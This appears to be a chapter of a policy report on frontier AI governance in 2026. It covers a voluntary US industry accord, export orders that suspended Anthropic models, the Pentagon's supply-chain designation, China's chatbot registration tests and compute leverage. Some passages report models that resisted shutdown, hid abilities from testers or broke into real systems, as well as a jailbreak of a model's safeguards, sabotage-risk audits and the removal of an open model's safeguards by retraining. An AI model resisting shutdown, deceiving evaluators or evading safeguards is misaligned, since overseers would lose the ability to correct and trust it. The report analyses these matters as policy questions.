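The outside audit requires the biggest change. An evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities and might find that it can write malicious software, while an auditor checks whether the company's controls work, such as whether its monitoring would notice someone using the model that way. Some labs had started to allow this broader kind of check. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Four of the six companies had also accepted outside testing of most new models under Europe's Code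 of Practice.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have made outside audits compulsory, but neither requirement survived. The six companies have now promised something similar, but each can choose its own auditor, and no law sets what the auditor must examine. The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit, and each company's reports go to its own board.

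The other commitments change less. A company that has a safety framework and a safety team can probably meet two of the December deadlines by renaming existing work and giving it a timetable. The standards due in January are internal, so each company can set its own minimum. The board review is only an aim. Even so, dates make failure easier to spot. By 1 January 2027, anyone can ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor, which is a yes-or-no question. Many of the 2023 commitments could not be checked that way.

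### The bill that stalled on the day of the signing

On 29 September, while Trump hosted the executives, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill for compulsory safety reviews. A single senator can stop this procedure, and Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the bill that day without a vote (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

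The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*) would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Labs would have had to put safety plans in place, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

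Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for independent judges. He also insisted that a federal law deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He was negotiating a different bill with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican majority leader John Thune. A mid-September draft from Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

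Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks were already at a standstill on the morning of the signing. Cruz objected to Warner's bill before the White House released the Accord's text later that day. The Accord therefore did not cause the deadlock, though senators knew the president was meeting the companies. Cruz's stated reasons were about who should hold the power and what should happen to state laws, and he said he shared concerns about AI safety.

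### Whether the agreements prepare binding law or replace it

One view is that these agreements are a first draft of the law. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations on much the same subjects came into force. Biden's order followed within months, and the safety frameworks that labs first published voluntarily became the basis of California's SB 53. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June 2026 order created the structure for a workable system but failed to make it compulsory.

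The following month, Warner tried to make mandatory a review much like the one Trump had just made voluntary. His bill, described in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require labs to give the NSA a model's parameters and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release. A lab that failed to comply would owe at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, or at least $36.5 million over a year. The bill has not become law.

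The Accord also allows for a later move to binding rules, since "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is weaker than the 2023 wording, under which regulation was expected. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's, both called the Accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as complete, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

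The opposite view is that the agreements take the place of law. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled what the House voted on. After the White House meeting, he would not commit to legislation and pointed to the layers of internal and external review the industry had promised. Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose.

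Supporters see nothing wrong with that. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the Accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard, but said some questions remained. A voluntary standard can change as quickly as the models do, and companies know their own systems better than officials do. But Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would put safety ahead of their share price. Anthropic was preparing an IPO at the time.

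More than three years after the first commitments, no federal statute requires a lab to test a model, hire an auditor or report a dangerous incident, but it is hard to show that the agreements are the reason. Republicans and Democrats in Congress disagree about state laws and about who should enforce a federal one, and would do so even without the Accord. Lawmakers who wanted compulsory rules borrowed from the voluntary ones, while those who didn't cited them as a reason to wait. Legislators in the states and in Europe went ahead with compulsory rules anyway.

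Heath's argument helps explain why a company might sign the Accord and also call for a law. A law requiring an auditor and a board committee will cost little for a company that already has both, but it may cost a smaller rival a lot. The same spending would also make it easier for Congress to require audits, because the companies could no longer call them impractical. If the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement became law after the six companies had kept their promises, it would mostly require what they were already doing, unless Congress also decided what an auditor must check and what happens to a lab that fails.

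## The US orders against Anthropic in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable AI models three days after their release. Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which made government review of new models voluntary and ruled out licences. Anthropic was already in court against the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had banned the company's products from its systems after a dispute over how the military could use them.

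### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Late on the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that one company needs an export licence for a stated activity. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. He wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of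 curbs on top AI models* (2026).

In export law, a person who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident is a foreign person. The order therefore covered both a student in Brazil and a French engineer working on a visa in Anthropic's own offices. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

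Two weeks of talks followed. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick. Chief executive Dario Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, which helped to reduce friction, according to people quoted by Fortune (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

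On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners and some American ones.

### Why lawyers called the order new

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an export poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

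The department had often sent is-informed letters to chip companies, mostly about particular customers or products for China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Biden administration had written a rule in January 2025 to control exports of some models' parameters. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

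Lawyers mainly doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a person in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they send text to Anthropic's servers and receive text back, but the model's parameters stay on the servers. Tech Policy Press described what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

The Commerce Department had long taken much the same view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export unless they also received the underlying technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on the department's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the department power over remote access. This suggests that the House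 did not think the department already had that power.

Foreigners inside the United States raised a related problem. Under the export rules, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California has exported it to that person's home country. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely answer that access might gradually give away the technology, because a rival can send a model a vast number of questions and train a copy on the replies. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though an engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code.

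The government could also have argued, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggested in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they gave information necessary to make or use hacking tools that the export rules already cover. That argument could justify a ban on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's order also stopped foreigners from asking for a translation or a recipe. To defend a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

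The regulation on military intelligence also fitted the order poorly, because it applies to particular users in particular countries, whereas Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual grounds for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal authority was plausible. The Harvard essay, written afterwards, called it "novel and uncertain".

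### The customer lawsuit

On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The American company, which has employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5 and said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export control statute, and that Congress had protected "informational materials", such as a model's answers, from a related kind of sanction.

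Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful. The government can still use its interpretation of the law in the future, as it could after Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption controls.

A lab may yield to an order even if it expects to win in court. Suppose an order stops sales of a model that earns $20 million a day. A lab that sues and gets the order suspended after 60 days loses $1.2 billion in sales, while one that settles after 18 days loses $360 million. The government can therefore get most of what it wants from an order that a court would eventually strike down, as long as its demands would cost the lab less than waiting for the court.

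### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick and Anthropic each described the settlement in public or in writing, with different emphasis:

| Subject | Lutnick's letter of 30 June | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and deal with them proactively | Investigate serious weaknesses quickly and let officials test new safeguards |
| New models | Work with the government on protocols and standards for releases | Give officials early access to models that greatly advance abilities relevant to national security |
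| Misuse | Tell the government about malicious activity | Report important patterns of misuse and share threat reports before publication |
| Research | Not among the listed commitments | Provide staff and computing power for joint work |
| Other labs | Not among the listed commitments | Work towards a shared, voluntary industry standard |

Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Anthropic presented its commitments partly as an expansion of nearly two years of voluntary work with officials, so it is hard to tell how much the order added. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove,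 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic changed the product by training a new filter. The filter blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the method Amazon had reported, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the testers did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the department needed to shut the model down.

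### GPT-5.6 and the claim of licensing in practice

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news", and the company said it was working with officials to make the model generally available. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

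The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does alone. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours rapid technological progress, calls the same arrangement involuntary licensing and complains that even the administration doesn't know what a lab must do to qualify.

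Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. At a House committee hearing in July, a member asked him how the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order, according to S&P Global (2026). When the official in charge of penalties says this, a voluntary process works rather like a compulsory one.

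But a licensing system usually gives companies clearer requirements than this one did. A drug company knows what kind of evidence the FDA wants, while a frontier lab in July 2026 knew only that the government might object to a release. No law required labs to submit their models, so officials could still miss a dangerous one. The government's power to stop a release also depended on an interpretation of export law that no court had tested.

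The government's new power is better described as a veto, which it could use without warning and might lose in court. For a lab planning a launch, that may be worse than a licence with published conditions. It also protects the public less, because it depends on officials hearing about a danger in time. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still called the arrangement "de facto" licensing, but it is unclear how regularly the government has used the veto since July, because the framework is unpublished.

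### The earlier dispute with the Department of War

Four months before the export order, the government had punished Anthropic for refusing to relax limits on its models. The military began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

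Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows a court's account of what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He also ordered military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for the department's classified systems a day later.

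The department invoked the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 when it could have let its contract with Anthropic end in the ordinary way. This rarely used law lets the department exclude a product that someone might sabotage or manipulate. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed this risk, and officials then had up to 180 days to remove it from the department's systems.

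The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Each court decided twice:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocks the wider government ban while the case continues |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Rules one designation unlawful |
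| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the exclusion under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |

According to MeriTalk, after the April decision Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still serve other agencies, and contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

Rita Lin, the judge in San Francisco, called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin noted that the department kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic straight after the designation, which it would probably not have done if it believed the company was a saboteur.

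The majority in Washington gave more weight to what Anthropic might do later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company would alter Claude so that it refused tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

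In this dispute, the government wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions that the company regarded as safeguards, rather than to make a model safer. The NSA and the FBI had similarly wanted companies to weaken encryption. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department by arguing that it must be able to rely on a supplier whose product is critical to its missions. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why contractors had to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

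### Three explanations of the June order

One explanation is that the US government can stop a frontier model whenever it chooses. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied within hours. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a long fight would have been difficult. By comparison, the European Commission's quickest result under the Digital Services Act took about four months.

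The order did much less to reduce the danger. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. They included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American officials had no power to withdraw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If they and Anthropic were right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers and deprived people defending their own systems of a useful tool. The government has not published evidence to settle the question.

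A second explanation is that officials had no proper procedure for dealing with a risky model and improvised one. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the statute requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that no other departments had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of the risks.

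The FDA had similarly improvised against Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, and Congress gave it a permanent power the next year. But Congress acted after more than 100 deaths, whereas Anthropic said nobody had told it of any harm from the weakness in Fable 5. Without deaths, Congress may see less need to replace the power improvised against Anthropic with a permanent one.

The two sides disagree about whether the government tried a gentler approach first. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that it had refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic refused because it thought the evidence was poor.

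A third explanation is that the administration was putting pressure on a company it disliked. Hegseth celebrated the export order, writing that it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote to Brown rather than Amodei.

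Two facts suggest that hostility toward Anthropic was not the whole explanation. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to want its best models shut down. The government also held back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. But it made only a request to OpenAI, before the launch, while it issued Anthropic a legal order after its launch and threatened prosecution. Officials probably had a real concern about hacking but treated Anthropic more harshly because of the earlier quarrel. The courts have not examined whether this is so, because Legion's lawsuit ended early and the rulings on the Pentagon's designation concern a different decision.

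In the statement it published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days earlier, in which outside experts would assess the model and there would be protection against political favouritism. On 30 June the company added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier labs. Anthropic had commercial reasons for wanting such rules, because investors dislike unpredictable risks and equal rules would stop the government from singling it out again.

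The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

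## China's registration of generative AI services before release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it with the internet regulator, which can refuse. No American law gives officials a similar power over AI models. China therefore helps to show whether governments follow AI firms because liberal democracies limit state power over private business, or because the firms understand the technology better than any government does.

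### How a service gets registered

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only for research or internal work is exempt.

A service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In other words, it could influence what many people think or bring them together to act. A chatbot that anyone can use easily fits that description. Registration usually works like this:

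1. The company tests its own service and writes a security assessment.
2. It applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It includes its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The local office checks the application, can test the service itself, and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing.
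4. The CAC decides, and publishes the names of the services that complete the process.

An app that only calls a model already on the list has an easier process and registers only with the local office. For example, a travel company could register this way if it added an assistant based on a DeepSeek model.

The Interim Measures do not specify the tests. TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, set them out in a 2024 document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard based on it followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company must test its service on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

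Two further tests measure refusals. The service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

Registration is officially a filing rather than a licence, and the Interim Measures do not specify the grounds on which the CAC may refuse it. In practice it works as an approval, because a company cannot sell to the public until officials are satisfied. Baidu, a large search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the regulator cleared it.

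If a company releases a service without approval, officials can punish it under China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover the violation, officials can issue a warning or order the company to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a national total of 748 at the end of 2025, so the total grew by two-thirds in ten months. The system has not stopped companies from launching many services,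 but the CAC's figures leave out failed and abandoned applications, so they do not show how strict the system is.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, after the success of ChatGPT had set off a boom in investment, as Ye (2023) reported in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*. The final version appeared about three months later. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and a comparison shows how much the government relaxed:

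| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt unless the company offers a service to the public |
| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy of answers | Must be "true and accurate" | Company must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Company must be able to ensure it is accurate and objective | Company must take effective measures to improve it |
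| Users' identity | Company must collect real names | No such duty in this text |
| Forbidden output | Company must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Company must correct the model, with no deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,500) | None of its own, though other laws still apply |

The government relaxed some rules but kept the ban on content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or undermines national unity. It also added a duty to report illegal content to the authorities and a power to block foreign services.

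Companies had until 10 May to comment on the draft rules. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng used public statements by companies and legal experts to infer what their comments probably said. These statements show that industry took part, but they can't link a specific change to a specific company.

The final text is some evidence that officials worried about falling behind. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final version, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry, which both want the industry to grow. They added a promise to give development and security equal weight, and a passage encouraging Chinese companies to develop their own chips and algorithms. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China the previous October.

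Some of the changes had a simpler cause, which is that companies could not have complied with the original rule. Language models sometimes invent facts, so no company could have guaranteed that every answer was true. If that duty had stayed, the CAC would have had to either ban every chatbot in the country or not enforce it.

### Political content and more severe dangers

The Interim Measures mainly address what a chatbot might tell people. They forbid obscenity, false information, and content that promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred, and they require companies to guard against discrimination and protect personal data. They do not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. The draft required companies to cut off users who wrote malicious software, but the final text refers only to "illegal activities".

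The 2024 test document goes slightly further by advising companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that helps with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no pass mark for these risks, although it sets precise ones for political and other harmful content. A chatbot could therefore meet all the numerical requirements without anyone testing whether it would help a user make a pathogen more dangerous.

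China deals with severe risks mostly in a separate series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in September 2024. The first version already mentioned access to knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, and AI escaping human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more of a "declaration". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version, published a year later, gave more attention to the misuse of weapons knowledge and introduced a way to grade risks, but still focused mainly on content.

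TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke into real computer systems outside a test. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. TC260 wrote the framework with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026).

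None of the three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework binds companies. TC260 offers them as guidance and says it hopes to build a consensus on good practice. Officials want companies to assess themselves, outside bodies to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks. But one CAC official admitted that regular professional testing of models' safeguards was still lacking, according to China National Radio's *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026).

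Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments, which carry no penalties if broken. Zhipu AI was one of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul pledges in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised through an industry association to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers.

Technical standards could turn some of this advice into requirements. China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Many Chinese standards are only recommendations, but companies can hardly ignore one that the CAC uses to judge their applications. If TC260 added questions about pathogens to the registration tests and set a pass mark, companies would have to train their chatbots to refuse such questions, and the government would not need a new law or agency.

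Officials have not made this a priority so far. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. It also found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

### The statements of November 2026

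On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose safety incidents and weaknesses, according to Ifeng's *China Fits AI With a "Safety Valve"* (2026). If these requirements become law, they could cover research and internal use, which the Interim Measures leave out. But Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under supervision.

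The agency had already promised on 31 July to speed up an AI law. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reports that China still has no single national law on AI. The announcement shows that officials want binding rules, but it doesn't show how strict those rules would be or when they would apply.

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning in *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival.

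According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that the essay may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI development. Most of the essay is about international cooperation. It recommends firm safety limits and emergency plans, but also room for industry to experiment.

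The journal also describes governments as followers that tend to respond to risks only after those risks have spread widely. A shorter version, Qiushi's *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), calls for an end to governance constantly lagging behind technology. Officials in Washington and Brussels have made much the same complaint.

### Whether the state led

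The Chinese government moved early to regulate generative AI. Its registration system for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or video feed, took effect in March 2022, according to *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). ChatGPT appeared eight months later. Officials could therefore extend a procedure they already used, and they knew what they wanted from it because the party had controlled political content in older media for decades.

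Companies, not the government, made the main technical choices in Chinese AI, although state funds have put a great deal of money into it. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, which paid for its early research. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the government put more emphasis on AI as a source of economic growth after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By July 2026 the planning agency was citing large models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another private company, as national achievements, according to TMTPost's *NDRC to Speed Up AI Law*.

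China's government therefore follows companies in design, as the US government does, even though it has far more power over business. This suggests that the technology is a large part of why governments follow, since the companies have the engineers and the practical knowledge. Control over release depends more on political choice. China required approval for release within nine months of ChatGPT's launch, without first having to match the companies' technical skill.

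The registration requirement led companies to delay launches, filter training data and teach chatbots to refuse certain questions, which goes further than California's law. But the Chinese government has used this power mainly to control political speech. It could also have used registration to test whether chatbots help with weapons, and has so far chosen not to.

Registration also gives the Chinese government little control over models once companies publish their parameters. The Chinese models Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 are open-weight (Zhou, 2026, *From Technological Change to Global Governance*). Ifeng cites a study in which Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads worldwide over a year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones.

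A company that offers one of these models to the public in China still has to register the service. Outside China, a user can change the model freely. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 that answered questions the original avoided for political reasons. Someone could use similar methods to remove a safeguard against weapons misuse. TC260 acknowledges in its latest framework that users can disable an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy.

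## What gives a government leverage over a frontier lab

No government can recall a model once thousands of people have copied its parameters, but officials can find the data centres where companies train the most capable models. To impose a safety requirement on a frontier lab, a government also needs people who can judge a model, enough political support to act, and laws that courts will uphold. It has more leverage if the lab can't easily leave its jurisdiction.

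### Chips and data centres

In the 1990s anyone with a personal computer could copy an encryption program and run it. But making a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which exchange results so fast that developers usually pack them into large data centres. Training one may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 of them use as much electricity as about 125,000 American homes. Serving a popular model also takes many chips, because millions of people use it at once.

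*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs use too much power to hide easily, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and officials can count the operations.

According to Barnett, a small number of factories produce nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the machines that print the circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this with the nuclear trade, where each type of dual-use product that exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the supply of AI chips depend on a single company. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

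The US government can put pressure on a lab through its chip supplier or cloud provider as well as directly. Restricting the lab's access to chips or cloud computing can stop a training run, but it can't show whether the model would be dangerous or whether the lab's safeguards work.

### Where control over hardware fails

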